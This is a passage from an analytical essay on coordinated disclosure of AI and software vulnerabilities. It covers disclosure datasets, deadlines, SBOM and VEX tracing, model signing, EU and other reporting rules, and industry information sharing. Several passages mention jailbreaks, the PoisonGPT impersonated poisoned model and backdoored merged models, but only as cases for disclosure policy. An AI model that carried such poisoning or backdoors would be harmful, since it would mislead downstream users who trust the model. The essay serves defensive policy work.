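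An attack that works on many models creates a horizontal case. CERT/CC calls such cases rare in ordinary software, but Bieringer and colleagues argue that attacks on AI are generally independent of the model, so horizontal cases may be common in AI. One provider might add a filter within a week while another needs three months to retrain. If the first provider then described the attack publicly, it would expose the second one's customers. A coordinator can ask them to publish together, but the attack would then have to stay secret until the slowest provider had fixed it, and the fastest provider's customers would have to wait until then for an explanation.

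### Disclosure datasets

Bieringer and colleagues propose pooling harmful inputs into batches, which they call "disclosure datasets". Batches suit retraining because a developer can train and test against hundreds of inputs at once. A mixed batch may also hide which company's product failed, which would make companies more willing to contribute.

Batches are too slow for urgent cases. If one came out every 90 days, the average input would wait 45 days, and an input found just after a release would wait about 90. Inputs that attackers are already using would have to go out before the next batch. A batch also concentrates the risk of a leak, since one careless recipient could leak hundreds of working attacks instead of one.

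Developers might also train their models to refuse the exact inputs in the dataset while slightly different wordings still worked. The independent body that Bieringer and colleagues want to oversee reporting could check for this by withholding, say, a fifth of each batch and testing the retrained models on it. Each input would also need a list of the model versions that failed on it, so that the retailer could tell whether its own model was exposed. With these additions, batches could work well for common attacks that no single supplier can fix, but they would add little for a flaw like PyTorch's, which one patch repaired.

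### Flaw disclosure with independent judges

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a broader process that also covers problems such as bias. A flaw, in this scheme, is any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The proposal has four parts:

- a fuller model card, the document that describes a model, stating what the model is for and what it is not for;
- a way to widen that scope when people commonly use the model for something its developer didn't foresee;
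- an independent panel to settle disputes;
- automated checks that help to submit and reproduce reports.

The panel exists because both sides can mislead. A finder can collect a few damning answers from a system that works acceptably overall, and a supplier can reject a valid report by citing statistics that outsiders cannot check. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, for example, so a repeatable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting but a single missed message is not. Some other failures are so serious that even a single case is worth reporting.

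The scheme would handle the retailer's chatbot reasonably well. If its model card stated that the chatbot explains the refund policy and never grants refunds, a false promise of a refund would clearly be a flaw, but if the card only warned that answers may contain mistakes, the retailer could dismiss almost any complaint. Suppliers write their own cards, so they have an incentive to keep them vague. The rule for widening the scope limits this only if the panel, not the supplier, decides when a use has become common.

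The panel might reach a different decision about the same jailbreak for each of the eight chatbot services, because their stated scopes could differ. That would be consistent with the rules but confusing for the public. The panel could do little about PoisonGPT, since only the hub could remove the model.

The deadline should keep running while the panel deliberates, because otherwise a supplier could dispute every report to gain a delay. There is little evidence about how the scheme performs. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of the proposal's originators describes it as mostly untested and explains that the second Generative Red Team, a public exercise in finding model flaws, was trying out parts of it. The panel is the part most worth testing further, because disputes like DeepSeek's currently end with each side keeping its own account.

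### Whether AI makes the deadlines too long or too short

A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. Anthropic no longer believes this. It reports that different finders increasingly discover the same vulnerability, though its announcement gives no rate. The security expert Himanshu Anand makes a similar argument in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

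Suppliers have more to fix, however. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports, and several said that their organisations were missing their own repair targets. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of these vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other vulnerabilities without telling Anthropic, but the backlog is clearly large.

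Both long and short disclosure deadlines can expose users to attack. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of discovering a particular flaw. They have a 26% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 60% chance within 90, so keeping it secret for 90 days is risky. But if the finder publishes on day 30 and the supplier can't finish the fix until day 60, every attacker has 30 days to exploit the flaw. If the finder had waited for the fix, the chance of attackers discovering the flaw first would have been 45%. A shorter deadline protects users only if it speeds up the fix or gives them some other way to defend themselves.

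Project Zero consulted suppliers before changing its policy, and they raised much the same concern. They also warned that engineers might fix a flaw that had a deadline before a more serious one that didn't, and that suppliers facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero responded by phasing in the 30-day limit over about 14 months. The phase-in is a sensible compromise for large companies, which can use the time to speed up their testing and releases.

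Deadlines are harder for volunteer maintainers, who may not have the time to meet them. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. Around 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites in June 2026 to give critical open-source projects a shared security response team, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). AI can also help with repairs. A speaker from the bank Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. That figure comes from a company with its own engineers, and volunteers would still have to review the fixes themselves.

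The two companies also disagree about whether to delay publication after a patch. Project Zero used to wait another 30 days so that users could install the patch, but has dropped the delay because attackers can now work out the vulnerability from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic generally still waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. Project Zero's reasoning is more convincing for open-source software, since the patch itself is public. Anthropic's delay does less harm than it might, because the company aims to alert defenders as soon as a patch is out.

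A 90-day deadline is now too long for a supplier that can fix and release its software within a week or two. Many volunteers need more than 30 days, at least until they get more help, and a developer who has to retrain a large model probably does too. Project Zero and Anthropic wrote their policies for software and set no separate deadline for retraining. Two dates would work better for a model, one within 30 days for an advisory and a temporary safeguard, and a later one for the retrained model and the details of the attack.

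## Telling downstream users whether they are affected

Once an advisory is public, its readers still have to find out whether it applies to them. The PyTorch record covers versions before 2.6.0, but the retailer didn't choose to install PyTorch. It came with vLLM, and there may be other copies on an analyst's laptop, on a forgotten test server or in other companies' products. Suppliers who heard about a flaw during the embargo can have an answer ready for their customers, but everyone else has to match the name in the advisory to the software they run.

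Inconsistent names and version numbers make affected copies hard to identify. PyPI calls the package "torch", while Debian calls it "pytorch". A copy built for particular Nvidia chips may have the version number 2.5.1+cu121, which a crude search for "2.5.1" could miss. Linux distributors often add a security fix to an old version instead of upgrading to the new one, so a repaired copy can look vulnerable to anyone who checks only the main version number.

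### From a list of components to an answer

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including those that other components bring in. If the retailer keeps one for each system, it can search all of them for PyTorch at once.

The search works only if the list and the advisory identify the component the same way. Two kinds of identifier are common. A package URL (PURL) combines the place that distributes a package with the package's name there. In `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`, the parts after "pkg" are the registry, the name and the version. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) instead uses the names of the supplier and the product. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) identifies vLLM with a string that begins `cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm`.

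Anyone can work out the PURL of a package on a public registry, but a CPE name has to match an entry in a central dictionary. Commercial software often isn't on any public registry, which is why the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) recommends CPE for commercial products and PURL for open-source ones. CVE records can now include both.

The advisory should also be machine-readable. The OSV format suits open-source packages because it lists the exact versions or version ranges affected. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) suits a company with many products because one file can give each product's status and remedy.

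A version match still shows only that the faulty component is present. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a supplier state whether its own product is affected. CSAF files can contain VEX statements, and so can several other formats. Suppose the retailer has bought a program that sorts photographs of returned goods, and that this program contains PyTorch. The complete chain for Case A might look like this:

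| Step | Example for the photo-sorting program |
|---|---|
| Bill of materials | `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1` |
| Advisory | `GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6`, alias `CVE-2025-32434`; package `torch` on PyPI; fixed in 2.6.0 |
| Match | 2.5.1 is earlier than 2.6.0, so the retailer's scanner raises an alert |
| VEX statement | Product: photo sorter 4.2; vulnerability: `CVE-2025-32434`; status: affected; action: install version 4.3 |

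### When "not affected" is justified

VEX has four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The vulnerability doesn't require any action in this product | Closes the alert |
| Affected | The product needs an update or some other protection | Follows the supplier's advice |
| Fixed | This version of the product contains a fix | Checks that it runs this version |
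| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | Takes precautions and checks again |

A "not affected" status lets downstream users stop investigating, which makes it the most useful status but also the most dangerous if it is wrong. The supplier therefore has to give a reason. The five standard reasons are that the component is absent, the component is present without the vulnerable code, the vulnerable code never runs, an attacker cannot control what reaches that code, or the product already has a protection that blocks the attack.

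The photo sorter could qualify as "not affected" even if it contains PyTorch 2.5.1. If it only ever opens the one model its supplier ships, and nobody else can replace that file, an attacker can't make it load a malicious model. If customers can add their own models, the "not affected" claim is false. A supplier also can't justify "not affected" on the grounds that nobody has reported an attack or that the damage would be small. Those are reasons to fix the flaw later, but the correct status is still "affected".

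Corgea's *vllm*, a copy of a vLLM advisory, notes that most models now use safetensors, a format that stores only data and isn't vulnerable to this kind of attack. But by default, vLLM falls back to the older format when a model has no safetensors file, and an attacker could exploit this by leaving that file out. A retailer that uses only safetensors files would therefore have to turn off the fallback before it could justifiably claim that its vLLM server is safe.

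### How a PyTorch flaw undid vLLM's fix

In January 2025, vLLM's maintainers published an advisory about CVE-2025-24357, a flaw in how vLLM loads models. GCVE's *PYSEC-2025-58* (2025), a record of the flaw, lists 0.7.0 as the fixed version. That version turned on PyTorch's restricted mode.

That mode was still unsafe in PyTorch 2.5.1, the version that vLLM's requirements file specified, so the fix didn't work for people who installed vLLM in the normal way. The follow-up advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), appeared on 23 April, five days after the PyTorch record, and covers every vLLM version before 0.8.0.

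The next table shows what a scanner would find on a server with vLLM 0.7.2 and PyTorch 2.5.1.

| Record | Package | Fixed in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-24357 | vLLM | 0.7.0 | No match |
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | 2.6.0 | Match |
| GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw | vLLM | 0.8.0 | Match |

The follow-up advisory has no CVE identifier of its own, in keeping with the rule that a library update is not a new vulnerability in the product that contains the library. A retailer that takes two ordinary shortcuts could therefore miss the problem. Its bill of materials might list only the packages that staff installed on purpose, which would leave out PyTorch, and its scanner might check only CVE records, which would leave out the follow-up advisory. The scanner would then report "no match" while the server is still open to attack.

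The follow-up advisory would also give a false alarm to someone who had managed to run vLLM 0.7.3 with PyTorch 2.6.0. Its text limits the problem to copies of vLLM that run with PyTorch before 2.6.0, but its machine-readable part gives only a single range of vLLM versions, with no condition on PyTorch.

A VEX statement listing vLLM 0.7.0 as "fixed" would have been wrong from the start, although only a small group could have known that in January. Suppliers should therefore date their VEX statements, name the dependency versions they tested, and review the statements whenever one of those dependencies gets a new advisory. Customers need to fetch the latest version of each statement instead of relying on the first one they received.

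### Adding downstream status to the CVE record

VEX statements are useful only to people who find them, and each supplier publishes them on its own site. In April 2026 the CVE Program began a pilot that puts a supplier's finding on whether its products are affected in the CVE record itself. The CVE Board gave the example of Microsoft adding its own status to a record about curl. Red Hat could likewise use the record for CVE-2025-32434, a PyTorch vulnerability, to report that none of its currently supported products was affected.

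According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), six suppliers could add information to CVE records by May: Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens. Each adds a labelled block, called a container, that identifies its own product, the upstream product, the relationship between them and the status. A supplier can instead link to a file elsewhere, ideally a machine-readable one such as a CSAF file. The rest of the record stays as the first CNA wrote it.

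A supplier's entry may disagree with the rest of the record. The CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot*, the project's working documentation, treats some disagreement as desirable, because a library can be more or less dangerous depending on how a product uses it. But a supplier that thinks the vulnerability isn't real has to use the dispute procedure rather than contradict the CNA in its container.

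Beforehand, the organisers worried most about a huge increase in data. More than 67,000 CVE records came out between January and mid-September 2026 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). If all 499 ordinary CNAs in the programme as of March gave a status for every record, they would produce about 33 million statements. Most suppliers would have nothing to add to most records, so the real number would be far smaller, but even a small fraction of 33 million would be a lot to store and keep up to date.

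Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* (2026) explains that the company had campaigned for the scheme. Siemens expects scanners to detect more of its affected products as a result. But it planned to wait before adding data on products known not to be affected, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Until it adds that data, its entries can help scanners find real problems but can't clear many false alarms, and reducing false alarms was one of the pilot's main aims.

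The pilot also leaves out many maintainers of AI software. Only suppliers that are CNAs can take part, so a project such as vLLM, which relies on GitHub for its CVE identifiers, can't add its own container. The production phase was due to end in July, with a formal review in August. The CVE Program does not appear to have published the result.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An ordinary SBOM for the retailer's chatbot would list vLLM and PyTorch but could omit the model they run. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) adds the model, the data used to train it and the models it was made from. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares an AI BOM to the ingredients list on a food packet and a model card to the nutrition label. A food company that learns of a contaminated ingredient can use batch numbers to recall only the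 affected products. The retailer would need the same kind of record to know which of its models came from a poisoned dataset.

The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both began as formats for software and later gained fields for AI.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | US minimum fields for software (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | AI profile, with fields for the type of model, its training and its limitations | A model component, which can contain a full model card | No separate fields |
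| Training data | Dataset profile, linked to the model by "trained on" | Datasets, listed in the model card | No separate fields |
| Parent models | "Descendant of" links | A pedigree section that lists ancestors | Dependencies only |
| Vulnerability status | Security profile with VEX statuses | VEX statements in the same file or a separate one | Not included |

SPDX and CycloneDX differ less for tracing a flaw than they might appear to in the table. SPDX gives each dataset its own record, which helps when many models share it. CycloneDX keeps more of the description with the model, which is convenient for a buyer who wants a single document. Nearly all of the AI fields are optional in both formats, so a valid file can contain nothing about the training data.

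In 2021 the US government set seven minimum fields for a software bill of materials: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its dependencies, the author of the bill of materials and the date. A draft that CISA published in August 2025 would add the component's hash, its licence, the tool that generated the bill of materials and the stage at which the tool ran. For models, the hash would be the most valuable addition.

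Other official and semi-official efforts address AI in more depth. Sheh and Geappen describe a community group under CISA that concentrates on models and training data and is working out which existing fields to reinterpret for AI and which new ones to define. TAIBOM, a British project, aims to describe everything from the training data to the system's results, but its work so far covers only a single neural network. Under an Australian government standard, agencies should manage the quality and traceability of data throughout the AI system, including data used after training.

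PURL can already identify a downloaded model. The PURL for the original model behind PoisonGPT would begin `pkg:huggingface/EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B`, followed by a code for the exact revision, and the imitation's would have "EleuterAI" instead of "EleutherAI". A program comparing the two strings would catch the missing letter, which a person could easily overlook. The retailer would still need an advisory that lists the bad model, and PoisonGPT never had one.

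### What a model signature proves

A bill of materials does not itself prove that it describes the file in use. Model signing helps users check this. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key, then compute the hashes again and compare them with the list. Some systems use a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's account instead of a permanent key, which leaves less for an attacker to steal.

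A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone signed them and that the signer controlled a particular key or account. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest, that the training data was clean or that the model gives true answers. Signing a bill of materials along with the weights makes later changes to it detectable, but doesn't make it more accurate.

Huynh and Hardouin could have given PoisonGPT a valid signature under the name "EleuterAI". The retailer would have caught the imitation only if it had required a signature from EleutherAI itself. Users therefore need a list of the publishers they trust, because a green tick next to an unknown name gives little assurance.

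If the Ultralytics publishing process had signed every release automatically, it would have signed the first two malicious releases in the attack too. The other two bypassed that process, so a strict check for its signature would have stopped them. Signing the library would have made no difference in Case A, because PyTorch 2.5.1 is a genuine release that contains a flaw.

### What nobody can trace

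Searching for a flawed model's hash finds exact copies but misses every fine-tuned version. Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, but they can leave this out or get it wrong. An investigator who has both models can compare their weights, and a close resemblance is good evidence that one came from the other. Someone still has to test the fine-tuned model to find out whether the flaw survived the extra training.

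Merged models make it even harder to tell which users are affected. People make them by combining the weights of several existing models, often by averaging, and other people then merge the results. If every model in a family had three parents, the latest one would have 9 grandparents and 27 great-grandparents, assuming no repeats. If one model is missing from the bill of materials, so are all of its ancestors. The accurate VEX status for most descendants of a model with a backdoor would be "under investigation", and it could stay that way for years if nobody has the time to test them.

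Training data is often undisclosed, and even a named dataset may not be traceable. Sheh and Geappen distinguish between those who create data, host it, define a collection and train on it. A web-scale collection can be just a list of addresses, so the people hosting the pages or pictures may not know that they belong to a dataset. The content at an address can also change, so two companies could download the same collection a month apart and train on different pictures, one set of them poisoned, while both bills of materials listed the same dataset name. Hashes of the downloaded content would distinguish the two sets, but only if the companies had kept them.

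Rented models are harder still, because the retailer has no file to check. A provider can change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing the model's name, so the retailer's bill of materials may be out of date even if the retailer has changed nothing. Dated model versions help if the provider offers them and doesn't change them. The retailer can also ask the model the same questions every day and investigate when the answers shift. This detects some changes but can't identify what changed, and random variation in the answers will cause false alarms.

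### How well the chain works in practice

The Plexal and GCSCC survey, in which 78% reported limited or partial visibility, is weak evidence about organisations in general. Its 18 respondents came from 13 organisations, so some described the same one. Even for a random sample of unrelated people, the 95% confidence interval would be about 55% to 91%. The answers are also opinions, and don't show whether anyone's component list was correct.

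At the CVE Program's October 2025 workshop, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, who runs a scorecard of CNAs, reported that more than 85% of them provided full severity scores and weakness types, but that software identifiers and patch details were less complete. NVD used to fill many of these gaps because it aimed to add product details to every CVE record, but NIST has given up that aim as the number of records has grown.

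Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on extending PURL to commercial software, told Starks that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable software identifier, which he called the programme's most important problem. Alrich gave no figure and has an obvious interest in PURL, but his complaint is consistent with Gamblin's scorecard. Without an identifier, even a perfect bill of materials can't produce an automatic match, so someone at the retailer has to read the description and guess which package is affected.

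There is much less evidence that VEX reduces the work. The CVE Program's pilot documentation leaves open whether scanners will use the suppliers' statements and how anyone would measure success. Workshop participants also doubted that VEX would be consistent, because there are so many ways to implement it. A fair trial would scan a few dozen systems whose contents are already known, with and without the VEX statements, and count both the false alarms removed and the real vulnerabilities wrongly dismissed. The second count matters more, as the vLLM 0.7.0 case suggests.

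## Reporting to authorities and sharing attacks with peers

A supplier that learns of an attack on its product may have to tell a government as well as its customers. Since September 2026, suppliers in the European Union have had to send a first report within 24 hours. Much other reporting is voluntary, and companies share details of attacks only if they trust the recipient.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

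| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | First deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and hardware | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread cases or critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
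| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 for the underlying duty |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
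| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| China's vulnerability rules | Suppliers of network products, including software | Any vulnerability in the product | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days | 1 September 2021 |

Only the Cyber Resilience Act and the Chinese rules deal with vulnerabilities themselves. The others generally apply only after a serious incident. The laws in California and New York cover only companies that train the largest models (in California, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations), so neither would require the maintainers of PyTorch or Ultralytics to report anything.

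The EU code and California law also define incidents differently. If someone steals a model's weights, a company that follows the EU code has five days to report it. In California, the same theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report can go to the police or another public safety agency.

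The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code specifies what that means in days.

Article 73 may take effect later than the table shows. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so postponing those rules would delay most of its effect too. A supplier should check the current consolidated text for its type of product.

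China's rules also generally bar finders from publishing a vulnerability before the supplier has a fix, and they bar finders from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the Log4j vulnerability, which an Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported to the Apache Software Foundation.

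### What triggers a European report

Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. It also covers severe incidents, including any that could put malicious code into a product or a user's systems.

When the PyTorch loading flaw became public, nobody had reported an attack that used it, so it would not have met the first test. The tampered Ultralytics releases would clearly meet the second. The vulnerability in Ultralytics' build process was never in the product itself, so a company would report it only as the cause of the incident.

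Most of the act takes effect on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers products sold before then, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. A supplier must report even if it no longer supports the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The supplier doesn't have to search its old products for attacks, or report exploitation it knew about before the duty began.

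Article 14 requires a supplier to report any exploited vulnerability its product contains, even one that came from somebody else's library. The article is less clear on whether an attack on one product that contains PyTorch obliges the suppliers of all other products containing it to report.

### A timeline from Monday at 09:00

Suppose the company that sells the photo-sorting program is based in the EU. At 09:00 on a Monday, its security team confirms that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the program. The table combines the deadlines in the act with the required fields in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

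| When | What the supplier does | What it has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, Monday 09:00 | Starts the clock and begins warning affected users | Any steps users need to take to protect themselves |
| Tuesday 09:00 at the latest | Sends the early warning | The company, the product, a title and, if known, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Wednesday | Publishes a setting that blocks the attack | – |
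| Thursday 09:00 at the latest | Sends the fuller notification | The general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit, what the supplier has done and what users can do |
| Week 2, Monday | Releases the patch | – |
| Week 3, Wednesday at the latest | Sends the final report | A full description, the severity and impact, the date and details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

The final report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. In this example the protective setting is such a measure, so a supplier that counted from the patch would be five days late. If no such measure exists, which is quite possible for a flaw in a model, the 14-day period never starts, but the response team can still ask for progress reports. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not such a measure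 exists.

The act sets no number of hours for warning users. If the supplier is too slow, the response team can warn them itself.

It may be hard to say when the 24 hours began. Under the Commission's guidance, a supplier becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. If a customer's vague complaint at 09:00 led to an investigation, and an engineer confirmed the attack at 14:00, the 24 hours would start at 14:00. But a supplier can't leave the complaint unread for a week and then claim that it knew nothing. The supplier needs its own dated notes, because the reporting platform doesn't record when it became aware of an exploited vulnerability (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

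Reports go through a single website, which ENISA upgraded on 4 November 2026, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The supplier chooses the response team in the country where it makes most of its security decisions, and ENISA normally receives the report at the same time. The response team then passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. A supplier outside the EU uses the country of its authorised representative. If it has none, it uses the country of its main importer, then that of its main distributor, then the one where most of its users are.

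ENISA advises companies to register only when they have something to report, because the national teams have to check each representative. This check doesn't delay the report. The platform launched without a programming interface, so someone has to fill in the form by hand. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *AI in every product*, an article by the law firm CMS. The act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

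### Open-source maintainers

A volunteer who gives software away generally has no duty to report under the act. Someone who charges for the software is its manufacturer. A "steward" falls between the two and is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, tells maintainers that nobody becomes a steward or a manufacturer by default, and that many projects will have neither.

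Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains where the boundaries lie:

- People who contribute code but don't control releases are not responsible for the product.
- A donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if the donations exceed its costs, unless donating is in effect the price of access.
- An individual who offers both a free and a paid version is outside the act for the free one.
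- A company that does the same has the duties of a steward for its free version.

The last rule matters for Ultralytics, which gives its package away on PyPI and sells commercial licences. It would probably be a manufacturer for what it sells and a steward for what it gives away. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and vLLM, also seems to be a steward.

Stewards have to report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they take part in development, and severe incidents only if these affect systems they provide for development. An attack on a project's publishing system could easily count as such an incident. According to ENISA's platform page, the stewards' duty will apply later, probably because it comes from Article 24, which takes effect with the rest of the act in December 2027. If the Ultralytics attack happened again today, the company might therefore have to report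 it for its paid product but not yet for the free package that most people download.

### Model weights and rented models

The act applies to software and hardware, and defines software as computer code. A file of weights consists mainly of numbers, so it is doubtful whether weights alone qualify. A model saved in Python's older format can also contain instructions, which makes it look more like software. The Commission does not appear to have settled the question.

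Weights that someone publishes free of charge, without making money from them, would be outside the act even if they counted as software. Hosting a file doesn't by itself bring a hub such as Hugging Face within the act either. Nobody would therefore have had to report PoisonGPT, which was in any case a research demonstration with no malicious attacker.

Weights inside a commercial product are covered along with the product. CMS argues that any business that builds a model into its product and sells the result under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it downloaded the model or uses it through a provider's interface. CMS also treats fine-tuning as a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which can make whoever did it a manufacturer. This is one firm's interpretation, and it would be harsh on a company that had changed only the tone of a chatbot's answers. The test in the guidance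 is instead whether a change affects the product's purpose, security risks or compliance.

For someone who sells weights as a separate download, without any software to run them, the safest course is to report an exploited flaw as if the act applied, because under the act a report does not in itself increase the sender's liability.

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers the retailer's chatbot depends on how shoppers use it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the act covers software that suppliers provide to users, which excludes programs that users only access remotely. A chatbot on a website is therefore normally outside the act. If the retailer puts the same chatbot in a shopping app, the app is a product that people install, and the server that runs the chatbot can count as part of it. A model rented from another company remains a separate cloud service if that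 company developed it independently. The retailer would then have to report an exploited flaw in its own app or server, while the model's provider might have no duty under the act.

### Should governments hold unpatched vulnerabilities?

Dozens of security specialists objected to the 24-hour rule in a 2023 open letter, while the act was still a draft. Suppliers often can't patch a flaw within a day, so governments would build up a collection of unpatched flaws. Spies or criminals could steal it, and a government's own intelligence service might be tempted to use it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) also warns of theft, calling the collection "an extraordinary target".

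The main reply is that attackers are already using every vulnerability that suppliers have to report, and an embargo would normally end once that happens. The early reports also contain little that would help someone write an exploit. The 24-hour report must include little more than the product's name and a title, and the 72-hour report only the "general nature" of the vulnerability.

The act also lets the response team that receives a report delay passing it on if spreading the information would be dangerous, for example while the supplier and finder are still coordinating a fix. In rarer cases, even ENISA gets only an outline. The European Commission set out the conditions for a delay in a further regulation, adopted on 11 December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

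These safeguards address the objection about theft reasonably well, although some risk remains. A report on a product sold in all 27 EU countries could reach 27 response teams and ENISA. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, as in CERT/CC's illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% (1 − 0.999²⁸). The safeguards do less to address the objection about spying, since Articles 14 to 17 don't expressly forbid governments from using what they learn for intelligence work.

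The objection is much stronger against China's rules, which require suppliers to report vulnerabilities to the ministry even if nobody has exploited them. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that the ministry shares these vulnerabilities with bodies including an arm of China's main intelligence service. A supplier that sells in both China and the EU could have to report a flaw found in testing to the Chinese ministry within two days without ever having to report it to EU authorities.

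### How companies warn each other

Reports required by law go to governments, but another company may need the same information sooner. Companies in many industries share such information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), usually a non-profit funded by its members. The US government encouraged industries to set up ISACs in 1998. Banks opened theirs the following year, and retailers also have one.

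If an ISAC member finds a malicious model file on its network, it can send the ISAC the file's hash, the internet address the file contacted and an account of how it arrived. Analysts check the report, remove the member's name, look for similar reports and send an alert. Other members can then search for the hash within minutes. Exact matching works well for files but less well for hostile prompts, because an attacker can reword a prompt so that it no longer matches.

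Members also need to know who they may share an alert with. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The examples below follow a warning to a security company that protects the retailer.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | The analyst on the call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Others in the same organisation who need it | The analyst's colleagues |
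| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients who need it | The retailer |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not the public | Other security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public advisory |

TLP relies on trust. Someone who ignores a label may lose access to future warnings but usually breaks no law. A label doesn't cancel a legal duty to report. The labels are also better suited to warning downstream users than to requesting a fix. If the retailer's security company learns under TLP:AMBER that a Python package is faulty, it can warn the retailer, but it needs the sender's permission to tell the volunteer who maintains the package. A sender who wants the flaw repaired should give that permission in the alert.

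### Why pilots report their own mistakes

People who want more reporting of AI incidents often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

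The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports.

A pilot sends NASA a form with a detachable strip for the pilot's name. Analysts may phone with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt and keeps the account without the name. If the FAA separately discovers the mistake, the pilot can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension, provided that:

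- the pilot filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The immunity is therefore limited, and the FAA can still record the violation. But a pilot who makes an honest mistake has a personal reason to report it, and NASA has no power to punish anyone. The number of reports shows that pilots trust the arrangement, but not how common each kind of mistake is, because pilots choose whether to report.

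### How far AI meets the same conditions

AI companies can already report in confidence to some bodies. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets anyone voluntarily notify the authorities about vulnerabilities and near misses, and requires the authorities to keep the information confidential. ENISA planned to add voluntary reporting to its platform after the September launch.

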